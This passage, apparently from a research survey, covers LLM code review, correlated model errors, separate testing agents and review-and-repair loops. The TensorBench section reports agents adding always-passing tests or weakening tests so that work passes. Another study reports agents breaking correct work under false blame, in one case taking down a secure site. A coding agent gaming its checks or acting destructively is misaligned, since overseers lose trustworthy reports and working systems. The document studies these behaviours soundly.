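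Outside models also produced their own kind of false positive, claiming that a tool or feature in the work didn't exist, possibly because the author's model had learned about it and they hadn't. A keyword search, which gives only an approximate count, found 136 such claims among their 1,995 false positives. An author agent that believed such a claim might replace a working library.

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied a software team's reviews from April to June 2026. Two to four models independently reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, and a person then decided which findings were real. The study covered eight model versions from five providers and 154 confirmed defects. Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the defects in the work it reviewed, 64.3%, but that work had only 28 defects. Gemini 3.1 found the smallest share, 15.4%, and the other six models found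 between 47% and 61%.

More than half of the defects (87) were found by only one model. For the median pair of models, both found 37% of the defects that either found. In Song's data, this overlap was 46% for Opus and GPT-5.4 and 52% for two fresh Opus sessions, so some of the difference between models also appears between two reviews by the same model.

Stone also calculated how many of the 154 defects a team would find with more providers:

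| Providers | Share of confirmed defects found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% |
| 4 | 88.7% |
| 5 | 100% |

This table exaggerates the benefit of adding providers. The list of confirmed defects consists almost entirely of what the models found, so the five providers together necessarily reach 100%. The table also counts defects in work a provider never reviewed as misses. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 found 47 of the 100 defects in the work it reviewed, but the table shows 47 of 154. Adding a second provider therefore covers work the first never reviewed, as well as giving a second opinion on the same work.

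No model reviewed the same work twice, so the data can't show how much a second review by the same model would have found. Stone acknowledges this weakness and another, that a Claude model helped draft the list of confirmed defects. The study also includes a counterexample, in which separate Opus sessions sometimes reviewed code that Opus had written. They missed some defects that other models caught, but they were the only reviewers to catch the two most consequential ones.

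### Why comment counts can't settle it

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has far more data. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests that one AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. A different product reviewed 45,269 of them, and the same product reviewed 208,145. (Some received both kinds of review.)

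Three of the four review tools compared wrote 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on code from their own product. GitHub's Copilot, for instance, averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. The fourth tool, Codex, averaged about 0.9 on both. If comment counts measured bugs found, these results would suggest that reviewers do better on their own product's code, the opposite of Greptile's result.

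The number of comments a reviewer leaves doesn't show whether they were right or how many bugs it found. The number also depends heavily on the reviewer's habits and instructions. In Caridad's early tests, Opus left seven or eight comments per review and GPT-5.5 left one or two. In one case GPT-5.5 identified a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, but left it out of its review. It reported the bug when given different instructions.

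The pull requests also differ between the groups. If Copilot's own pull requests are larger, or come from projects with stricter settings, they will attract more comments whoever reviews them. Nobody knows how many bugs each one contained, so the share that the reviewer found can't be calculated. Two products can also run on the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb raise these problems themselves and make no claim about which pairing reviews better. They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model, a related one and an unrelated one.

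### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

Stronger models seem to make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

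Different models' errors can also be very similar outside such tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If two reviewers each missed 40% of bugs and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, the second would catch only 14% of the bugs the first missed. But the correlation is probably lower in code review than in forecasting, where a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Song's data also suggest a much lower correlation for code review.

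Shared errors are especially damaging when the models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Code reviewers don't need to vote, because a pipeline can check each reported bug against the code, and a majority vote would discard defects that only one reviewer finds.

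In a study of written code, however, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and recorded which tests each program failed. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and programs from the same model did so even more often. The stronger models seem to differ partly because weak models share simple mistakes. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models produced none.

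Both findings may be right because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs fail on the same tests. The second question is closer to the correlation in the formula. Neither study tested reviewing or the strongest current models, so it isn't known whether today's best models miss the same bugs.

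Nogueira and colleagues also simulated systems that run three programs and take the majority result. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement possible if the programs failed independently, compared with 27% for programs from one model. Still, no combination was more reliable than the strongest model alone.

Choosing a reviewer model from a different company doesn't guarantee that it will make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used two Qwen models, with 27 and 9 billion parameters, and a Gemma model from Google. The larger Qwen model's errors were more similar to Gemma's than to the smaller Qwen model's. Developers choosing a reviewer are better off measuring which bugs each candidate misses than picking one by its maker.

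### Programs by separate authors

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million random tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had worked separately, but they had the same specification and the same difficult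 geometry.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that these critics had misdescribed what they did. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described the supporters' approach of making teams as independent as possible by isolating them and requiring them to work in different ways. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. Hatton later argued that several versions can still do better than one even if their failures are correlated.

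In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Pairs of faulty programs from different agent tools failed on exactly the same tests in 87 of 158 comparisons (55%), only a little less often than pairs from the same tool (34 of 52, or 65%).

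Most of the shared failures came from one misunderstanding. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs can outvote. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, because two programs that both have it outvote a third that is right. The worst groups still failed 419 tests.

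## Does a separate testing agent catch the coding agent's mistakes?

A separate testing agent catches some of the coding agent's mistakes if most of its tests are right. If too many are wrong, the code gets worse, because the coding agent changes working code to make them pass. Either outcome is possible even when the tester has its own context and the coding agent can't edit the tests.

### When the code and its test share a mistake

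An agent that tests its own code can check it only against its own reading of the request. If that reading is wrong, the code and the test can share the same mistake, and the test will pass.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. The agent doesn't think of empty lists, so it fixes the function for ordinary lists and tests it with an ordinary list. The test passes, but the bug is still there. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, since it can overlook empty lists again for the same reason.

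In ExecCritic, a separate agent writes the test, and it exposed a bug in the coding agent's patch for Django, a Python web framework. Django was supposed to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The coding agent's first patch checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true. Python counts an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. The test agent had never seen the patch, and the patch failed its test. The coding agent then changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

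### AgentCoder's test designer

The idea of a separate testing agent goes back at least to 2023, when Huang, Bu and colleagues argued in *AgentCoder* that if a model writes tests straight after the code, in the same conversation, the code influences the tests. They had a test designer agent write the tests from the requirements alone. An ordinary script then ran the tests and sent any errors back to the programmer agent.

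With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the system solved 79.9% of HumanEval, compared with 71.3% for a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests. The gap was wider on a version of HumanEval with extra tests (77.4% against 61.6%). The test designer's tests were correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the single agent's tests.

Separating the agents may not explain all of this. The designer was prompted to cover ordinary cases, edge cases and very large inputs, and Huang and colleagues credit careful prompting for the accuracy of its tests. As with the expert procedures in the data-science experiments, better instructions might have helped a single agent too.

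Another of their comparisons shows more clearly that the second agent's tests helped little until they were run. The programmer agent solved 61.0% of HumanEval without the designer's tests and 64.0% when it read them and judged for itself whether its code would pass. When the script ran the tests, the agent solved 74.4% after one round of corrections and 79.9% after five.

About one in eight of the designer's tests on HumanEval was still wrong. Huang and colleagues warn that a wrong test could lead the programmer to break correct code, but they leave measuring this to later work.

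### What wrong tests do to correct code

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each write a program and ten tests from the same problem description. If the program failed any test, the model could try to repair it.

GPT-4o predicted the correct output in 89.8% of its HumanEval tests, but all ten tests were right for only 59.1% of the problems. On the other 41%, even a perfect program would have failed at least one test. If the wrong tests had been spread at random, only about 34% of the problems (0.898¹⁰) would have had ten correct tests, so the errors must cluster on certain problems, probably the ones that are easiest to misread.

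One of their examples contains both kinds of error. The task is to shift the digits of a number to the right, but to return them reversed if the shift is larger than the number of digits. One test gives 51234 as the answer for shifting 12345 by 6, which ignores the reversal rule, so the program fails even though its answer, 54321, is right. The program's real bug is that it also reverses the digits when the shift equals the number of digits, and none of the three tests shown tries a shift of 5. A model that trusts these tests will remove the correct behaviour and leave the bug in.

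The results for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, show how often each error occurred. The two error rates here follow from the percentages that Chen and colleagues report:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs correct before any repair | 89.3% | 33.1% | 6.0% |
| False alarm rate (correct programs that failed the model's tests) | 63% | 85% | 100% |
| False approval rate (wrong programs that passed them) | 18% | 3% | 3% |
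| Change after one repair, if told only that the program was wrong | +0.6 points | +8.0 | 0 |
| Change after one repair, if shown the failed test | −3.8 points | +2.9 | +2.6 |

False alarms did more harm here than the false approvals expected from shared misreadings. GPT-4o's tests failed nearly every program, right or wrong, like the harsh reviewer in the invented batch of 100 patches. The low false approval rates are therefore weak evidence that the tests found the actual bugs. On medium problems, repair helped mainly because about 70% of the programs that failed the tests were wrong. On easy problems, nearly 87% of the programs that failed were correct, so most repairs could only do harm.

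Seeing the failed test was usually worse for the model than being told only that something was wrong, presumably because the test's wrong expected answer gave it a specific target. On a stricter version of HumanEval, one round of repair with the failed tests in view lowered the four models' scores by between 3.7 and 7.9 points.

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected answers. They showed the model only the values of the program's variables during execution and let it decide whether anything was wrong. This mostly avoided the losses but improved results only slightly. GPT-4o's score on the stricter HumanEval rose from 87.8% to 89.0%, a gain of two problems out of 164.

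These models date from 2024, and the programs were short. Newer models write much better tests, but ExecCritic shows that wrong tests can still do harm in real codebases.

### Tests that must fail first

ExecCritic handles each bug report in four steps:

1. The test agent gets the bug report and the original, buggy code, but no patch. It writes a test in the project's own test framework, the exact command to run it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. The statement must also list other plausible readings of the report that the agent considered and rejected.
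2. The harness, an ordinary program that controls both agents, runs the test on a clean copy of the buggy code. The test has to fail there, and for a reason to do with the code's behaviour (a missing dependency doesn't count). The test agent gets five tries. If none succeeds, the harness submits the repair agent's first patch as it stands.
3. The harness freezes the test. The repair agent, which wrote its first patch from the same report, may edit only source files. It sees the output of the test but not the test file.
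4. If the patch passes, the harness submits it immediately. If not, the repair agent can revise it up to five times, or submit it anyway if it concludes that the test is wrong.

The second step throws out tests that pass on the buggy code, since they can't have detected the bug. It can't throw out a test with the wrong expected answer, because that test fails on the buggy code too. Tao and colleagues therefore checked the tests afterwards against the project's real fix, which neither agent saw. They counted a test as a success only if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code.

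They ran the system on SWE-bench Verified and kept the repair agent the same while they changed who wrote the tests. The repair agent used Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. They also trained a second version of it, and a test agent based on the same model. The resolved rates are averages over three runs:

| Who wrote the tests | Tests that failed on the bug and passed on the fix | Resolved rate, original repair agent | Resolved rate, trained repair agent |
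|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| The Qwen model after training | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark (its hidden tests) | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The repair agent scored 3.9 points lower with tests from the same Qwen model than it did working alone, a difference of about 20 of the 500 tasks. This happened even though the pipeline had the commonly recommended safeguards: a separate role, a fresh context, tests written before the tester could see any patch, and no permission to change them.

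The loss must have come from correct patches that failed the test and that the repair agent then broke. When the first patch passes, the harness submits the same patch it would have submitted without a test, so a test that is too easy cannot lower the resolved rate. Chen and colleagues found the same damage from false alarms in short programs. It happened here even though the repair agent could have submitted its patch despite the failed test.

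Tests from GPT-5.6 turned the loss into a gain of 4.1 points. The hidden tests, which no real pipeline would have, produced a gain of 8.2 points. The benefit grew with the share of sound tests, but not in proportion. The trained Qwen tester wrote sound tests much less often than GPT-5.6, yet the resolved rate with its tests was only about a point lower. This may be because its training rewarded tests that distinguished good patches from bad ones.

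### Training the tester and the repairer

Tao and colleagues trained the test agent in two stages. It first learned from 5,000 recorded sessions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing tests, which raised its success rate from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. In this stage, the agent earned nothing for a test unless it failed on the bug and passed on the fix. Above that, the reward depended on *balanced accuracy* over up to eight other patches already known to be right or wrong, which in terms of the two error rates is

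balanced accuracy = 1 − (false approval rate + false alarm rate) ÷ 2

A test that fails every patch has a false approval rate of 0 and a false alarm rate of 1, so it scores 0.5, the same as a test that passes everything. Only tests that sorted every patch correctly got the full reward.

The repair agent's training rewarded it most for a correct first patch, somewhat less for a patch corrected after a failed test, and very little for one that passed the visible test but failed the rest of the benchmark's tests. The trained pair resolved 72.6% of the tasks, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent without tests. Of that gain, 7.1 points came from better first patches and 4.3 from the tests.

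The trained test agent learned only from Python projects. It did about as well on Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%) as on Python, but much worse on C (26.1%) and Java (2.4%).

### A model that tests its own work from a separate context

Tao and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 for both roles, which makes a same-model pipeline with a fresh context for the tester. Its resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. So a strong model can benefit from tests that it wrote itself in another session, without a second model. (GPT-5.6 might also remember some of this benchmark's fixes, which would make its tests better than they would be on new bugs.)

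On SWE-bench Pro, the same arrangement barely raised the resolved rate, from 61.6% to 62.3%. The hidden tests raised it to 73.4%, so there was still plenty to fix. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests covered too little. Each one focuses on a single behaviour, but a typical SWE-bench Pro task has three tests that must go from failing to passing (the average is about 14), compared with one in SWE-bench Verified (the average is about 3). This explanation is reasonable, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. If it is right, a pipeline that stops at the first passing test will do worst on large changes, where review matters most.

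### What separation does and doesn't provide

Tao and colleagues use "independence" to refer only to "the generation context and write permissions". They note that the two agents' errors may still be correlated, because both can misinterpret the same bug report. If the tester in the leave-page crew made the same mistake about public holidays as the planner, its test would fail a function that handled Christmas Day correctly.

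Similarly, agents that check a running program in a browser need to know what the page should show.

The experiment also can't show how much the separation itself contributes, because every version with generated tests used a separate test agent and was compared with a version that had no test feedback. Isolating the effect would require a version in which the repair agent writes its own test in its own session and gets the same number of revisions.

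Tao and colleagues point out that the comparison also wasn't matched for compute. The full system gets extra model calls to write the test and up to five extra rounds to revise the patch, though it used few of those rounds in practice. In the 120 runs that needed revision, the trained repair agent took an average of 13 extra turns, compared with a limit of 200 for a first patch. But the test agent made 40 model calls in each of the two cases that the paper describes in detail. A single agent with that much extra compute might also have improved.

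In one of those two cases, a test gave the repair agent evidence that it couldn't easily dismiss and that another look at the code might not have provided. Sphinx, a documentation tool, was splitting the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma. The agent was confident enough to submit a first patch that changed an unrelated part of Sphinx. The test output then showed the garbled text `str) name (dict(str,)`, which the agent traced to the right file. It fixed the problem but left its irrelevant first edit in place.

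### Should the tester see the code?

ExecCritic hides the patch from the tester so that the patch can't influence the test, but this also means the tester can't look for the patch's particular mistakes. FixAudit, presented in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), instead shows the tester the code. It trains one small model to act as both an auditor, which reads the current program and writes a test to break it, and a fixer, which repairs the program.

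One of their examples is a program that calculates how far lanterns must shine to light a whole street. The program checks the gaps between lanterns and the gap at the far end, but not the gap before the first lantern. An agent that reads the code can notice the omission and test the program with lanterns at positions 8 and 9 on a street of length 10. The program returns 1, but the correct answer is 8. A tester who knows only the problem description has no particular reason to try that arrangement.

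FixAudit solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four sets of contest problems when its auditor could see the program, and 30.0% when it couldn't. On LiveCodeBench, the difference was less than one percentage point.

About a quarter of the auditor's checkable tests had the wrong expected answer (24.4% on one problem set and 29.2% on another). Tang and colleagues therefore treated a failed test as a hint and rewarded the fixer only for passing the benchmark's real tests. When they required the fixer to pass the auditor's test, the average fell to 31.1%. This fits the results from ExecCritic, where the repair agent may also overrule a test.

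Reading the code helps the testing agent choose inputs, but the agent may also take the expected answer from the code, which hiding the code prevents. In the leave-page function, the line `while day < end` suggests trying a booking that starts and ends on the same Monday. The function returns 0 for that booking, but the tester should get the expected answer, 1, from the plan or the request. FixAudit used small models and contest problems with complete descriptions, so its result may not carry over to large codebases with vague bug reports.

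### Who may change the tests

An agent that can edit the tests has an easier way to make them pass than fixing the code. Yan and Kjolstad (2026), in *TensorBench*, looked for this in 1,393 runs by seven coding agents. The agents had to add features to Scorch, an open-source tool for computing with large tables of numbers, and write tests for them. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then inspected each run for signs of cheating, including weakened or deleted tests and new tests that would pass whatever the code did. The percentages are shares of the runs that got a verdict:

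| Coding agent's model | Runs with a verdict (of 199) | Added a test that always passes | Weakened an existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 199 | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138 | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 199 | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 196 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 188 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 141 | 25.5% | 1.4% |

The agents rarely weakened an existing test, with about eight cases in 1,173 runs. But the task descriptions told them not to run the test suite, so they seldom saw the failures that might have led them to change a test. The rate could well be higher in a loop that keeps returning failures to the programmer. Removing the programmer's permission to change existing tests has little downside, so even a small risk justifies it.

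Tests that always pass were much more common for some models than others. These tests typically call the new function without checking its result, or catch and ignore any error it raises. The figures count runs with at least one such test, so a quarter of Qwen's runs, rather than a quarter of its tests, were affected.

The verdicts are fairly uncertain. The two judges agreed only modestly on whether a run was clean (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For most agents, a run got a verdict only if both judges agreed. But only GPT-5.5 judged Opus 4.7's runs, and only Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.5's, which may be why Opus 4.7 looks worse than Opus 4.6.

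TensorBench also contains evidence that an agent's own tests can expose its mistakes. In 37 of Opus 4.7's 70 failed runs, all the existing tests passed and the only failures were in tests the agent had added. In one run, it wrote 53 tests for a new function, and one failed because the function silently converted high-precision numbers to a lower precision. The agent had tested for a requirement that its own code broke, so running the tests would have revealed the mistake without a second agent. However, Yan and Kjolstad have no hidden tests, so they can't tell how many of the passing runs contained a mistake shared by the code and the tests.

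A separate tester that can't edit the code can still write empty tests. For bug fixes, ExecCritic's rule that a test must first fail stops most of these, because a test that always passes will also pass on the buggy code. The rule is weaker for new features, because a test that merely calls the feature will fail before the feature exists and pass once any version exists, even a wrong one. A pipeline needs another check on its tests there, such as running them against deliberately broken code.

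## How many rounds of review and revision help?

Two to four rounds of revision bring most of the gain when the feedback comes from tests. If it comes from a language model reading the code, even one round can do more harm than good when most of the code was already correct.

In a review loop, an agent produces work, a reviewer criticises it, the agent revises it, and a rule determines whether to repeat or stop. In the leave-page crew, the tester would report that the week came out as 4 days instead of 5, the programmer would change `<` to `<=`, and the loop would stop once the tests passed.

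### Early results, and what has changed

Two papers from 2023 made the review loop popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, give feedback on it and refine it. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had an agent write down reflections on a failed attempt and keep them in memory for the next one. Park and Choi argue that both methods assume a model can judge its own output reliably. Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged that assumption, also in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which found that without outside feedback, models failed to improve their reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

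Early results on code were mixed even with outside feedback. GPT-4 got better at repairing its programs from error messages, but GPT-3.5 often didn't and sometimes got worse, according to the history in Arimbur (2026), *How Many Tries Does It Take?*

Those models are now several generations old. In Arimbur's own experiment, all seven newer models improved when they saw the error messages from failed tests, and even the small Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.1% to 76.8% on HumanEval. Some models can now improve code just by rereading it. In the cross-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 improved its contest solutions this way, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

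### When a round helps

Suppose a coder gets a share *a* of its tasks right. A round of review and revision can raise or lower that share:

- The reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong work, and the author repairs a share *r* of what the reviewer caught. This gains (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r*.
- The reviewer rejects a share *f* of the correct work, and the author breaks a share *h* of that while trying to fix it. This loses *a*·*f*·*h*.

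So *d* is 1 minus the false approval rate, and *f* is the false alarm rate. After the round,

accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*·*h*) + (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r*

In a hypothetical example, the reviewer and author have *d* = *r* = *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3. If the coder was right 60% of the time, accuracy after revision is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.61, a gain of 1 point. If it was right 80% of the time, accuracy after revision is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73, a loss of 7 points. Review hurts the stronger coder because it has more correct work to break and less wrong work to repair.

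Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the break-even accuracy:

*a*\* = *d*·*r* ÷ (*d*·*r* + *f*·*h*)

Here that is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or 62.5%. A round helps below this threshold and hurts above it. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) derives the same rule for answering financial questions. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tests a version of the formula on chemistry, where it predicted that 4.5% of answers would still be wrong after correction, and 4% were.

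What happens over several rounds depends on whether approved work comes back for another review. With the same invented rates in every round, the accuracies would be:

| Loop | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything again each time | 60% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| | 80% | 73.0% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Stops on approval | 60% | 61.0% | 62.9% | 64.2% |
| | 80% | 73.0% | 74.7% | 75.8% |

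A loop that reviews everything again pulls every coder towards the break-even accuracy, so the strong coder ends up no better than the weak one. A loop that stops on approval sends back only rejected work, which contains more errors than the original batch, so the later rounds help a little. The strong coder still never gets back to 80%. (Real rates won't stay constant. The bugs that survive a round tend to be the harder ones, so *d* and *r* should fall, and there is no similar reason for *f* to fall.)

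### Measured repair and harm

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured all four rates in a repeat of Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs. Each model gave a verdict, explained it and proposed a fix, and Farrag then ran the fixes. The models caught 99.2% of the buggy programs, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests.

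They also rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct. But Farrag checked the rejected programs against their written requirements and found real defects in many of them. With corrected labels, the false alarm rate was 5.9%. Of the fixes to programs that passed this check, 28.9% broke the program or didn't run, though this estimate comes from only 121 fixes.

The table puts these rates next to two other experiments. The break-even column applies the formula to each.

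| Reviewer and work | Right before review | Wrong work repaired (*d*·*r*) | Correct work broken (*f*·*h*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag: six models, planted bugs in short programs | – | 92% | 1.7% | 98% |
| Xiang and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7 reviews GPT-5.5, contest problems | 72% | 79% | 6% | 93% |
| Xiang and colleagues: GPT-5.5 reviews Claude Opus 4.7, contest problems | 91% | 30% | 12% | 71% |
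| Tanveer: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviews itself, maths problems | 52% | 19% | 6% | 76% |
| Tanveer: gpt-oss-20b reviews Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, maths problems | 52% | 25% | 0% | No loss seen |

Farrag's rates would make review worthwhile for almost any coder, but nearly every bug in those programs was easy for a current model to spot. Xiang and colleagues tested reviewers on errors that a strong model had left in its own solutions. GPT-5.5 repaired only three of Claude's ten errors, so the break-even accuracy for its reviews is very uncertain. Claude's drafts were well above it, however.

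In Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Gemini solved 100 olympiad maths problems, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once. When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 52% to 58%, which could be chance. A reviewer from another developer caught 56% of the wrong answers but rejected one correct answer, and accuracy rose to 64%.

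Self-review did little damage here only because Gemini mostly did not act on it. Gemini rejected 18 of its own correct answers but kept 15 of them anyway, and it changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped to 43%. A pipeline that makes the programmer agent act on every review comment removes this protection.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a verified correct state, then falsely blamed their work for a later problem that the agents had no way to check. Of 14 models running in Claude Code, the worst-performing model damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. In one case, somebody blamed a website's security certificate for an error, and the agent removed the certificate setting even though it recognised that this would take down the secure site. These tests are close to a worst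 case for *h*, because a code reviewer's objection usually comes with code that the author can run.

Barrak's results for a planner, executor and critic pipeline are less clear-cut. The repair and harm rates were 2.66% and 0.25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic, 3.04% and 1.90% with Claude, and 5.20% and 0.89% with GPT-4o. The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all answers, each critic raised accuracy, Claude by about one percentage point. If the repair rate is a share of wrong answers and the harm rate a share of correct ones, the Claude critic would lower the accuracy of any pipeline that was already right more than about 62% of the time. The critics also revised answers to multiple-choice questions, not code.

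The formula treats each piece of work as wholly right or wrong, which understates the harm in a large codebase, where a revision can break something else even when the criticism is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through chains of linked requests. After a miss, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed. The agents repaired a third to a half of their misses in one round, but the share of work in which they broke something else rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

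### Rounds that run the code

Arimbur's loop runs the benchmark's own tests, returns the error message to the model, and stops when the tests pass. False alarms can't occur, so accuracy can only rise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on 257 short Python problems show how quickly the gains shrink. The last column follows from the pass rates:

| Repair round | Problems solved | Share of the remaining failures repaired |
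|---|---|---|
| 0 (first attempt) | 63.8% | – |
| 1 | 86.8% | 64% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 38% |
| 3 | 93.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6% |

Across all the models, two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain from four rounds. Models repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names, but only about 45% of logical mistakes, where the program runs and gives the wrong answer.

In *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of repair in five tools that write code, write tests or translate between programming languages. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh. Where the gains levelled off depended more on the tool than on the model.

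Some of the first-round gain comes from information the developer could have put in the opening prompt, rather than from debugging. Kiecker and colleagues ran one tool with and without the tests in that prompt. The first repair raised the completion rate by about 5% with the tests and by 871% without them. Without the tests, the model was mostly finding out what the tests required.

Repeated rounds of repair work less well for larger changes. In *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), loops for removing security flaws worked best when the fix stayed within one file. Across a whole project, later rounds often had to fix side effects of earlier ones.

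Some loops alternate between fixing and breaking the same code. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) followed repeated repairs to infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks. In 28.5% of 5,968 scenarios, at least one security check went from passing to failing and back, or the reverse. In the standard setup, only about 37% of the checks that a repair broke passed again later. The same could happen with the leave-page function if a reviewer without the plan objected to `<=`. The programmer would change it back to `<`, the tester would fail it, and the next round would start from the same point as the first.

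### Song's test of a second review

Song followed up Cross-Context Review by testing whether a second round of review in a new session finds more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces, each with five planted errors. Song compared a single fresh review with three kinds of second round. In the first kind, the second reviewer saw only the piece, as the first reviewer had. In the second, it also saw the first reviewer's questions, and in the third, it saw both the questions and answers to them. The answers came from a new author session that was given only the piece and the questions.

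| Review | Findings per piece | Planted errors found (of 5) | False positives | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Second round with the work only | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

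A second round found slightly more of the errors but added far more false positives. When it included questions and answers, it found one new error for every nine new false positives, and it found nothing new in half the pieces. A third round, tried in a small pilot, did even worse.

Song's main explanation is "false positive pressure", in which a reviewer that has already found the easy errors invents others when asked for more. Reviewers who saw the questions and answers also tended to criticise the answers instead of the work. Telling them not to do this reduced the false positives only slightly.

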